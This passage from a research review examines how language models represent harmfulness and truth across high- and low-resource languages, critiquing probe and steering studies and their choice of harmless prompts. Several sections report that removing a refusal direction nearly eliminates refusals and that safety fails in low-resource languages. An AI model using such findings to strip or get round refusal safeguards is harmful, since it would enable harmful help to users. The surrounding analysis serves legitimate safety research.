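The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so a non-refusal in Amharic isn't necessarily harmful help. Some single-language figures also vary widely between judges. Llama refuses 57.0% of harmful Japanese prompts according to GPT-4o-mini, but about 95% according to PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier. The gap between tiers depends less on the judge. With another classifier, Qwen3Guard, average refusal of harmful prompts changed by less than 4 percentage points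 in the four low-resource languages where Aziz and colleagues could compare the judges.

Next, they computed a single harmfulness direction for each model by pooling activations from all ten high-resource languages. They used the layer at which removing the direction reduced refusal most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). Removing it in the middle layers cut refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The pooled direction worked better than the English one in Qwen and Gemma, as the offset formula predicts, and about equally well in Llama.

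They used this direction to score the prompts in every language. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages. Every low-resource result was far above 0.5, including the one for Amharic in Qwen, where the model refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts. The AUROC values don't depend on the refusal judge, because they use only the prompts' own labels. So a complete lack of harmfulness information can't explain the missing refusals.

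But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones. To test whether the lower scores affected refusal, Aziz and colleagues added the direction in increasing amounts. Refusal recovered in many low-resource settings, and in Qwen the lower-resource tiers needed a larger addition before refusal peaked. As with Yoruba in Gemma, the prompts may start lower along the direction, or the later layers may respond to it less strongly. The curves cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the larger additions also made the model refuse harmless ones.

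### How ranking can survive when refusal fails

In the two-dimensional example at the start, every harmful prompt in the second language scored above every harmless one, yet three quarters of the harmful prompts fell below a threshold set using English prompts. Refusal may fail in the same way if the later layers respond only to scores above a fixed level.

There are two ways for harmful prompts to end up below that level. The whole language may have lower scores, harmless prompts included, or the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may be smaller. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses whenever a score exceeds 1.5:

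| | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| All scores lower | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weaker signal | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 50% | 7% |

In the last two rows, the harmful prompts have the same average score and the model refuses half of them. Lower scores on harmful prompts and the need for a larger addition could therefore result from either a uniform shift or a weaker signal. AUROC does distinguish the two, but a value of 0.86 is compatible with a signal half as strong as in English. The results of Aziz and colleagues therefore rule out a signal of zero, but not a much weaker one.

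A uniform shift should make refusals of harmless prompts rarer, but all three models refuse these prompts more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This suggests that the shift is not the whole explanation. Some of these refusals may be statements of uncertainty about the language, as Faruna found in African languages, and would then have little to do with the harmfulness score.

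Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues may largely be describing the same thing. A harmful prompt that lies between the harmful and harmless clusters also has a lowered score. Wang's group calls this a failure to separate harmful from harmless prompts, while Aziz's group calls it a failure to act on an existing separation. If the signal is merely weaker, both descriptions are partly right. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, is too strong for this evidence. In the conclusion, they are more careful and allow that the scores can "weaken or shift".

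The pooled direction probably contains refusal as well as harm, since it comes from languages in which the models refuse most harmful prompts, and from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. A high AUROC in Swahili might then come from a refusal signal too weak to produce a refusal. The model would still have to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though it could be doing so partly by topic or style. Balani and Panda object that the separation shrinks in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones.

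### Support from other experiments

Kompella and Mahajan provide independent evidence that Sarvam-30B can recognise harm but fail to refuse. They studied prompts in five Indian languages that the model had answered, pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. When they added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generating the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. When they added the harm direction in a single pass, the probability of refusal words rose, but the increase faded within about two layers.

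The low rate for harmless prompts makes this result more informative than the addition curves of Aziz and colleagues. It shows that the model can still refuse selectively in these languages when the harm signal is stronger. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. Detection does work in the Indian languages, but it is weaker than in English. The harm direction is only 59% to 67% as long, and a probe is about 7 percentage points less accurate.

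They also suggest where refusal might fail. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. At layer 11, the experts whose use correlates most with harm are often the same in English and the Indian languages, with an overlap of 0.43. By the last layer the overlap is 0.03, no higher than chance. A harm signal that the languages share in the middle of the network may therefore be processed by different experts near the output, and safety training in English may have changed only some of them. This part of the evidence is correlational. Sarvam-30B was also designed to handle these languages, so the result may not apply to a model trained on little text in the language.

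*Minionese* finds signs of both kinds of failure. Its probes are trained separately in each language, so they test whether the model encodes information about harm in any direction. For translated prompts, the probes' AUROC is at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all but the lowest tier. Swahili is in the group where the probes can detect harm, yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with 96% of harmful Swahili prompts. These prompts also scored almost the same as harmless ones along the English refusal direction, so the failure in Swahili looks like an action failure.

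In Yoruba and Zulu, by contrast, the probes perform close to chance in the late layers of all three models. This looks more like a recognition failure, although the signal may be present in earlier layers and then fade. Aziz and colleagues found a usable Yoruba signal in the middle layers of two of the same models, though their harmless prompts were less closely matched to the harmful ones. The Swahili probes were trained on pairs that differ in a few harmful phrases, so they may be detecting individual words rather than the harmfulness of the request.

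*LASA* (2026) also suggests that models can recognise harm in Swahili prompts but fail to refuse them. In a two-dimensional plot of one model's intermediate layers, harmful English and Swahili prompts form one cluster and harmless prompts in both languages form another. *LASA* attributes the failure to safety training that is tied to high-resource languages, while the model's understanding is shared across languages. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, so the result adds only modest support.

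### Prompts that stay unrefused

If the only fault were a low score, raising it should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this in the six low-resource languages with a method that adds the direction only when a separate classifier, calibrated on a few examples from the target language, labels a prompt harmful. Some harmful prompts still got through, either because the classifier labelled them harmless or because the model answered despite the addition:

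| Model | Harmful prompts still unrefused | Of these: classifier error | Of these: answered despite addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The last two columns break down only the failures that remained after steering, so they don't show what caused the original failures. A classifier error also doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise harm, because the classifier reads only ten directions at one layer and can miss information held elsewhere. In all three models, the harmful prompts that were still not refused after steering were on average closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method corrected. This suggests that an unclear signal causes some of the remaining failures.

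Gemma refused almost every prompt that the classifier caught, so its later layers seem to work well once the score is high enough. For Qwen in Amharic, however, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts as harmful, but the model still answered 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the addition. The cause could be an action failure in later layers, too small an addition, or garbled Amharic that the judge counted as a non-refusal. In Burmese, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were classifier errors, so the same model needs a separate diagnosis for each language.

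Zhao and colleagues' question about harm would be a useful further test. Researchers could show Qwen the harmful Amharic requests it answers and ask, in English, whether each could cause harm. If it responded "Certainly" to these and "No" to similar harmless requests, that would be much stronger evidence that it recognises harm than a high AUROC is. If its responses didn't distinguish the two groups, Qwen would probably need better Amharic training data, and adding a direction would not be enough.

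## How the choice of harmless prompts changes the result

An AUROC measures how well a direction separates harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts. If the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in length, wording or topic, a direction can score well without capturing any information about harm. This matters for the dispute over action failures because Aziz and colleagues compare harmful requests only with ordinary Alpaca instructions, even when the harmful requests come from other benchmarks.

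Alpaca instructions are easy negatives because they don't look much like the harmful requests. Hard negatives are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Balani and Panda found that probes trained on English worked almost perfectly in low-resource languages with easy negatives. With hard negatives, the same kind of probe did much worse in Swahili and Telugu, and barely better than chance in Amharic.

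### What separates AdvBench from Alpaca

The usual contrast takes harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca. A probe can use almost any difference between the two datasets to tell them apart. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Other copies of the datasets may be punctuated differently, and Balani and Panda don't mention checking theirs. They did check length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on their easy set.

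Wording is a stronger cue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, and the probes classified new prompts from the same datasets with over 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rewrites correctly. So the probes had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

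When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to capture it. This may be right, but they asked about prompts from the original datasets, where counting words is also enough to tell safe prompts from harmful ones.

A probe's score therefore needs a baseline computed from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this baseline the floor and measures how much of the remaining range the probe covers:

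$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98. If a classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.95, the probe closes 60% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1. If the classifier also scores 0.98, the probe does no better than word counts, and its score is no evidence that the model has computed anything about harm. Balani and Panda don't report a word-based baseline, and the random direction that Aziz and colleagues use as a control doesn't provide one.

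### Matched prompts in English

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested the usual kind of direction on pairs of English prompts with the same topic and sentence frame but different consequences. On new prompts from separate harmful and harmless datasets, the direction had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On the 163 matched pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.590 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.605 in Mistral-7B and 0.690 in Qwen2.5-7B. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the harmful prompts would have correctly classified only 8% to 22% of the harmless ones.

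The direction still carried some information about harm. The harmful prompt scored higher than the harmless one in 66% to 85% of pairs. AUROC was lower because it also compares prompts from different pairs, and a harmless question about explosives can outscore a harmful one about fraud.

The models also encode more than this direction captures. In a revised version of the paper, Schwarz fitted a difference-in-means score to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, correcting for how activations vary within each class. The score had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on 70 new matched pairs. A low AUROC on matched prompts can therefore mean that the probe was fitted to the wrong examples.

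Matched pairs can have textual cues of their own. Schwarz trained classifiers on word and character counts from the pairs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.85. On pairs from a different batch, their AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.60. Much of the signal therefore came from quirks in how each batch was made. The AUROC of probes trained on activations also fell, from about 0.9 to between 0.66 and 0.78, but stayed above that of the text-only classifiers.

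*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that activations provide useful information beyond the text alone. In all four model families it covers, probes beat a text classifier by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. But a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one English test set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, so calibration can fail badly even when the language stays the same.

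Hard negatives, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, don't always lower the score. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, and tested them on the hard negatives in XSTest. The average AUROC was between 0.975 and 0.998, depending on which harmful prompts the safe ones were compared with. Balani and Panda cite this paper as evidence that hard negatives cause a collapse, but the weak result they quote comes from ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier. The probe results aren't a matched test, because the harmful prompts came from other datasets. Most of the models also had only about 1 billion parameters.

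### Nine languages with easy and hard negatives

For their easy condition, Balani and Panda used AdvBench and Alpaca. For the hard condition, they took both classes from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts to them. They translated the prompts into nine languages and ran them through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. For each condition, they trained a logistic regression probe on the English prompts only, at the layer where it worked best in English. The table gives its AUROC:

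| Language | Tier | Qwen: easy | Qwen: hard | Aya: easy | Aya: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
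| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the 95% interval for Amharic with hard negatives runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have been guessing.

An extension of the offset formula shows how easy negatives can hide such a loss. Suppose prompts differ in two perpendicular directions, one for harm and one for a surface feature such as sentence form. Individual scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. In the easy set, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 along the surface direction in every language. In English they also differ by 4 along the harm direction, so difference-in-means gives a direction halfway between the two. If the harm signal in another language has strength $\beta_\ell$, the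 gap between the average scores is

$$\frac{4\beta_\ell + 4 \times 4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}}$$

In the hard set, the surface feature is the same in both classes, so the English direction is the harm direction and the gap is just $\beta_\ell$. The AUROCs are then:

| Strength of the harm signal | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (English) | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 |

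A language with no harm signal still scores 0.977 with easy negatives. The numbers are only illustrative, but they resemble Qwen's results for English, Swahili and Amharic.

The decline may also be more gradual than AUROC suggests, because AUROC barely changes near 1 even as the signal weakens. If scores follow a normal distribution, Qwen's hard-negative results imply a signal of 3.9 standard deviations in English, 2.1 in Hindi, 1.1 in Swahili and 0.2 in Amharic. Hindi's AUROC fell by only 0.069 between the two conditions, but its signal would be about half as strong as English's.

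### Translation quality and tokenization

Poor translations could produce the same pattern. To test this, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping character sequences. Telugu (68.6), Arabic (67.7) and Vietnamese (67.6) had nearly equal scores, but in Qwen, switching from easy to hard negatives lowered AUROC by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin also had similar chrF scores (61.9 and 62.4), but AUROC fell by 0.204 in Swahili and 0.035 in Mandarin.

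A general difference in translation quality is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, chrF scores the whole prompt, while one word can decide whether an XSTest prompt is harmful. If "kill a Python process" is translated as a phrase about killing a snake, most of the sentence is still correct, but the prompt no longer tests what it was meant to test. Such errors are plausible because the translator was a small version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters. Native speakers would need to check whether each translated prompt still matches its label.

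A second possible cause is tokenizer fertility, which here means the average number of tokens in the translation per English word. In Qwen it ranges from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Splitting text into many small pieces may weaken the signal that reaches the last token. Fertility correlates with the loss in AUROC at 0.59 in Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.72 in Aya (p = 0.029). Hindi is an exception in Qwen, because its fertility is slightly higher than Amharic's (5.34 compared with 5.16) but its AUROC falls far less.

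Balani and Panda used partial correlations to separate these explanations. With chrF held constant, resource tier correlates with the loss at 0.695 in Qwen and 0.709 in Aya. Their reported p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, match those for an ordinary correlation over nine languages. Subtracting a degree of freedom for the control variable raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, so this evidence is borderline.

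When they also hold fertility constant, the correlation with tier falls to 0.280 in Qwen and 0.419 in Aya, and neither is significant. Fertility isn't significant either once they control for tier and chrF. Nine languages are too few to separate three related explanations, so these results don't rule out an effect of tier.

Telugu, Swahili and Amharic have the three largest losses in both models, and a random ordering of the nine languages would put those three at the top only one time in 84. The difference between them and the other six languages is probably real, but anything the three have in common could be the cause. The evidence for a steady decline across tiers is weaker, because Mandarin loses more than Vietnamese in both models.

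### Which labels did the study use?

Balani and Panda misdescribe the prompts in the hard condition. They write that their 200 "harmful" prompts are XSTest's contrast set, which they describe as safe requests made to resemble unsafe ones, but the contrast prompts in XSTest are the unsafe ones. If both classes had been safe, the experiment would not have tested anything about harm.

The mistake appears to be only in the text, because the study's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts match the sizes of XSTest's unsafe and safe sets. If the 200 harmful prompts had come from the safe set, only 50 safe prompts would have remained. Swapping the two labels throughout wouldn't change the AUROC. The paper doesn't link to any code or label file that would show which labels were used.

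### Other differences between the two conditions

The harmful prompts also change between the two conditions, from AdvBench instructions to XSTest's unsafe prompts, although Balani and Panda say that the conditions differ only in how surface form relates to meaning. The XSTest prompts may be harder to recognise in Swahili for reasons unrelated to the harmless prompts. Testing the same harmful prompts against both kinds of harmless prompts would avoid this problem.

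The hard probe also reads a later layer than the easy probe. In Qwen, it reads layer 23 of 28 instead of layer 13, and in Aya, layer 20 of 32 instead of layer 3. Balani and Panda reasonably suggest that subtle harm takes more processing to recognise than surface cues do. However, Wang and colleagues found in an earlier study that refusal directions in Qwen are most similar across languages at layers 15 to 19. A probe at layer 23 may transfer poorly because the languages' representations have begun to diverge again. Results for every layer would show whether probes transfer better to Swahili in the middle of the network.

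The test prompts are also translations of the training prompts. With 450 examples and 3,584 dimensions, a probe can fit features of individual prompts in addition to harm in general. It may then do well in Spanish partly because each Spanish prompt has activations close to those of its English original. The probe would lose this advantage in Amharic, which the model handles less well. The English score comes from prompts held out of training, so the probe did learn something general, but the other languages also need to be tested on translations of held-out prompts.

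The interval for Telugu, 0.666 to 0.899, is suspiciously wide. It extends about 0.12 on either side of the estimate, but with 200 and 250 prompts, sampling error can't produce much more than 0.06. The Telugu result may be based on far fewer prompts than the paper states, or the interval may be wrong. This matters because the main translation control depends on Telugu.

Balani and Panda's measurements may reflect refusal rather than harmfulness. They say they measure harmfulness because they read the last token of the prompt, but they apply the chat template first, so this token belongs to the template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by whether the model will refuse. If Qwen isn't going to refuse harmful Amharic prompts, their activations at this position may resemble those of harmless prompts, even if Qwen detected the harm at an earlier token.

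Finally, they ran both models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may damage low-resource languages more than English.

### What the action-failure account can still say

These flaws make the size of the loss uncertain, but the criticism of easy negatives doesn't depend on the multilingual data. An AUROC above 0.85 against Alpaca prompts doesn't show that a model recognises harm in Amharic, because differences in topic or phrasing could produce that score. Aziz and colleagues therefore haven't shown that the representation of harm is intact in low-resource languages.

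They could reply that the failures they study involve blatant requests. To refuse an AdvBench prompt, a model only has to tell it apart from ordinary instructions, and a general signal for dangerous topics would be enough for that.

English refusals may depend on a broad signal for dangerous topics. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), Schwarz extracted refusal directions from harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same topics, such as hacking and defensive cybersecurity, and reported that removing these directions from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model eliminated no refusals. If the broad signal is also present in Swahili and the model still answers, the model has failed to act on it, even if it can't distinguish killing a person from killing a process. This argument holds only if the Swahili signal reflects dangerous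 topics rather than sentence form. The rewriting test that Wang, Wei and colleagues used in English could check this in Swahili.

A weak signal may also be enough to act on, since adding the direction restores many refusals in low-resource languages. Testing this requires measuring how often the model refuses hard negatives after the direction is added. Kompella and Mahajan come closest to measuring this. They used matched prompts in Indian languages, and Sarvam-30B refused most of the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones.

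An English probe at the last token may also miss information about harm that is present elsewhere. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that English probes often miss jailbreaks whose unsafe content is detectable at earlier tokens. In *Minionese*, probes trained on each language separately could still distinguish closely matched Swahili prompts. In Swahili, the harm signal may therefore be weaker or differently placed, and the model may also fail to act on it. In Amharic, it is more plausible that the model fails to recognize the harm, at least when the harm is subtle.

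Balani and Panda suggest adding the English direction to see whether it restores the separation between harmful prompts and hard negatives. At the layer where the vector is added, this shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUROC can't change. A more useful experiment would add the direction and count how many prompts of each kind the model then refuses, using translations that native speakers have checked.

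## Truth directions across languages

Truth directions avoid part of the problem with harmless prompts, because true and false statements can share a template. A correct translation also keeps a statement's truth value, so truth should be a good test of whether English directions work in other languages. But few researchers have run that test, and most multilingual studies measure something other than whether a statement is true.

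### How negation added a second dimension

Marks and Tegmark built their 2023 truth directions from lists of short English statements, including 1,496 about the locations of cities. To check whether these directions only tracked how plausible the text was, they also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were generally poor at telling true statements from false ones.

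Negation was a bigger problem. In Llama-13B, the truth direction for statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were almost opposite. Marks and Tegmark suspected that each direction mixed truth with another feature that accompanies truth in one set of statements and falsehood in the other. Training on both statements and their opposites improved generalisation.

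In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. A general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ separates true from false statements of both kinds, and a polarity-sensitive direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ reverses under negation. Let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average activation is then roughly

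$$\mathbf{h} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + y\,\mathbf{t}_G + y\,p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

The difference between true and false statements is $2(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P)$ for negated ones. The dot product of these two vectors is

$$4\left(\|\mathbf{t}_G\|^2 - \|\mathbf{t}_P\|^2\right)$$

so they are perpendicular whenever $\mathbf{t}_G$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ have the same length. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer, a direction learned from affirmative statements tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. Equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancel $\mathbf{t}_P$ and leave only $\mathbf{t}_G$.

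A probe trained on affirmative English statements therefore contains both directions, and either could change from one language to another. The polarity-sensitive direction may well be shared across languages. Nguyen and colleagues found that an English negation direction also worked in the other languages they tested, though they did not test truth directions.

A dataset name and a paper title in this literature misleadingly suggest multilingual evidence. Marks and Tegmark's dataset "sp_en_trans" contains 354 English sentences about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained on number comparisons classified these sentences with at least 92% accuracy, which shows transfer between topics but doesn't test the probes on Spanish input. "Universal" in the title of Bürger's paper means that the same two-dimensional structure appears in different models, such as Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B.

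*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bürger and colleagues' English probes generalised to some extent to German statements in one brief test. German is a high-resource language closely related to English, so this result is weak evidence about how the probes would perform in Swahili or Amharic.

A truth direction can also fail when the topic and language stay the same. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones. A test in another language should therefore use the same conversational format as the English one.

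### Statement truth, correct answers and answerable questions

Papers on "truthfulness" and "hallucination" probes use three kinds of label: whether a given statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether a question has an answer.

Whether an answer is correct depends on what the model says, unlike the truth of a given statement. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German but named other places in Hindi and Bengali. The same question therefore has the label "correct" in two languages and "hallucination" in two others. A detector of correct answers may also respond to the model's uncertainty, which is related to truth but distinct from it.

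A question can be unanswerable in every language. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has no correct answer, because OpenAI released it. To identify the question as unanswerable, the model needs to detect the false assumption, but it doesn't need to recall the release date.

Gaps in a model's knowledge complicate all three targets, a problem with no close parallel for blatantly harmful requests. If a model can't recall in Hindi that Mertzon is the capital of Irion County, its activations for a Hindi sentence saying so may contain no truth signal. An English truth direction would then fail on that sentence even if both languages used the same direction.

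### True and false statements in other languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) machine-translated the city statements into 15 languages and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each. They tested five Qwen-1.5 and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen-7B, probe accuracy was 99% in English and 98% in German, but only 50% in Hindi and 39% in Tamil.

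The results depend heavily on the model. In Gemma-7B, the probes were 70% to 81% accurate in eight of the nine languages that Li and colleagues call low-resource, including Burmese, Telugu and Hawaiian. Accuracy in Chinese, which they class as high-resource, was 76%, the same as in Hindi. So the information the probes detect is often present in low-resource languages, at least in this model.

Tamil's 39% is too far below 50% to be chance, since the test set has about 300 statements. The probe was probably detecting individual cities instead of truth. The dataset has one true and one false statement about each city, so a probe that memorises the label of one statement will tend to give the other the same label, which is always wrong.

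Li and colleagues also compared the probes' weight vectors across languages. In their main example, which used hotel reviews labelled by sentiment, German and French had cosine similarities above 0.6 with English in most layers, while Tamil, Telugu and Oriya stayed below 0.3. They report a similar pattern for the city statements. As with the Bashkir refusal direction, the low similarities may only reflect noise, because many of the probes for low-resource languages did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one language works on another.

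Xiao and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that languages share a truth direction. They translated about 6,000 true and false statements into seven languages and fitted one linear direction to the English statements and all their translations together. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction separated true from false statements across topics, and the languages formed parallel groups. The offset formula predicts this pattern. However, the evidence is a plot, apparently of the same statements used to fit the direction. The languages were also fairly well-resourced: English, five other European languages, Indonesian and Thai.

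### Questions with false premises

For questions with false premises, Xiao and colleagues tested English probes in lower-resource languages. Annotators edited a set of English questions so that true premises became false and false ones became true, for example by changing "Google" to "OpenAI" in a question about ChatGPT. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. The researchers then trained a linear probe for each language and layer and tested each probe in all eight languages.

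The English probe transferred best at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. Transfer was much worse in the early layers and declined again near the output, which fits the idea that languages share a representation mainly in the middle of the network.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from language offsets, which Xiao and colleagues corrected by moving each target-language activation $\mathbf{h}$ by the difference between the two languages' means:

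$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{source}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{target}}$$

This improved transfer considerably without retraining the probe. It requires text in both languages but no labels.

The remaining gap almost disappeared when they instead fitted a matrix that maps activations for questions in the target language to activations for the same questions in the source language. A matrix can also rotate and stretch the activations, so an offset alone doesn't explain all the differences. Fitting the matrix requires translated questions but, again, no labels for which ones have false premises.

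Probes trained on Khmer lost the least accuracy when applied to other languages. After Xiao and colleagues projected the other languages' activations into the Khmer space, the Khmer probes did better on those languages than on Khmer. The researchers suggest that the projection removes irrelevant details. A simpler possibility is that the signal is stronger in the other languages, so the same direction separates the questions more clearly there.

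The Khmer result contrasts with the poor refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik. The Khmer probes were trained on hundreds of labelled questions, whereas the Bashkir refusal direction may have come from only about 30 prompts. A low-resource language may therefore be a good source of directions if there are enough examples and their labels don't depend on the model's behaviour.

Xiao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to translate Khmer questions into English raised average probe accuracy across languages by 2.3 percentage points at the best layer. The training examples had no labels for which questions were answerable, so the gain probably comes from better alignment between languages.

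### Detecting the model's own mistakes

The evidence on correct answers is less encouraging. Datta and colleagues asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities in all but Urdu. They used a small neural network to predict whether each answer was correct, based on the model's final-layer activations at the first token of the answer.

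When the detector was trained and tested in the same language, its performance fell less from English to other languages than the models' accuracy did. For questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to about 0.70.

Comparing these percentages directly exaggerates the difference, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but almost no correct capitals. In Urdu, the detector lost about a third of its lead over guessing, and the models lost about two thirds. On the humanities questions in Bengali, both lost roughly 60% of their lead. The models' accuracy fell from 66% to about 42%, where guessing gives 25%, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to about 0.62.

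Training the detector only on English was much worse. Datta and colleagues tested this with a version that reads attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. These are its average AUROCs on the questions about capitals:

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
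| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The English detector performed close to chance in Hindi and Urdu, but a detector trained on those languages found a usable signal. The models therefore encode some information about their mistakes in both languages that the English detector misses. A single detector can work in all five languages if its training data includes them.

Datta's result is weak evidence against a shared direction, because the detector is nonlinear and reads the final layer, where the languages' representations have diverged again. Xiao and colleagues got much better transfer from middle layers, though for a different target. Running Datta's experiment on the residual stream at a middle layer would show how much of the failure to transfer comes from the choice of layer.

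Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows AUROC for each combination of training and test language:

| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
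|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Phi-4-mini loses nothing from English to Arabic, although the paper states that transfer consistently lowers performance. ALLaM and Silma, both built specifically for Arabic, transfer worst, so good Arabic ability is not enough to make an English detector work. The test has only 193 questions, which makes the sampling error several points. Silma's 0.43 is therefore probably no different from guessing, and the small losses in Qwen and Aya may not be real.

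These results aren't direct evidence about truth directions either. The detector is a neural network that uses measures such as how much the activations change between layers and the model's confidence in each token. Two languages could have very different truth directions but similar values on these measures, or the reverse.

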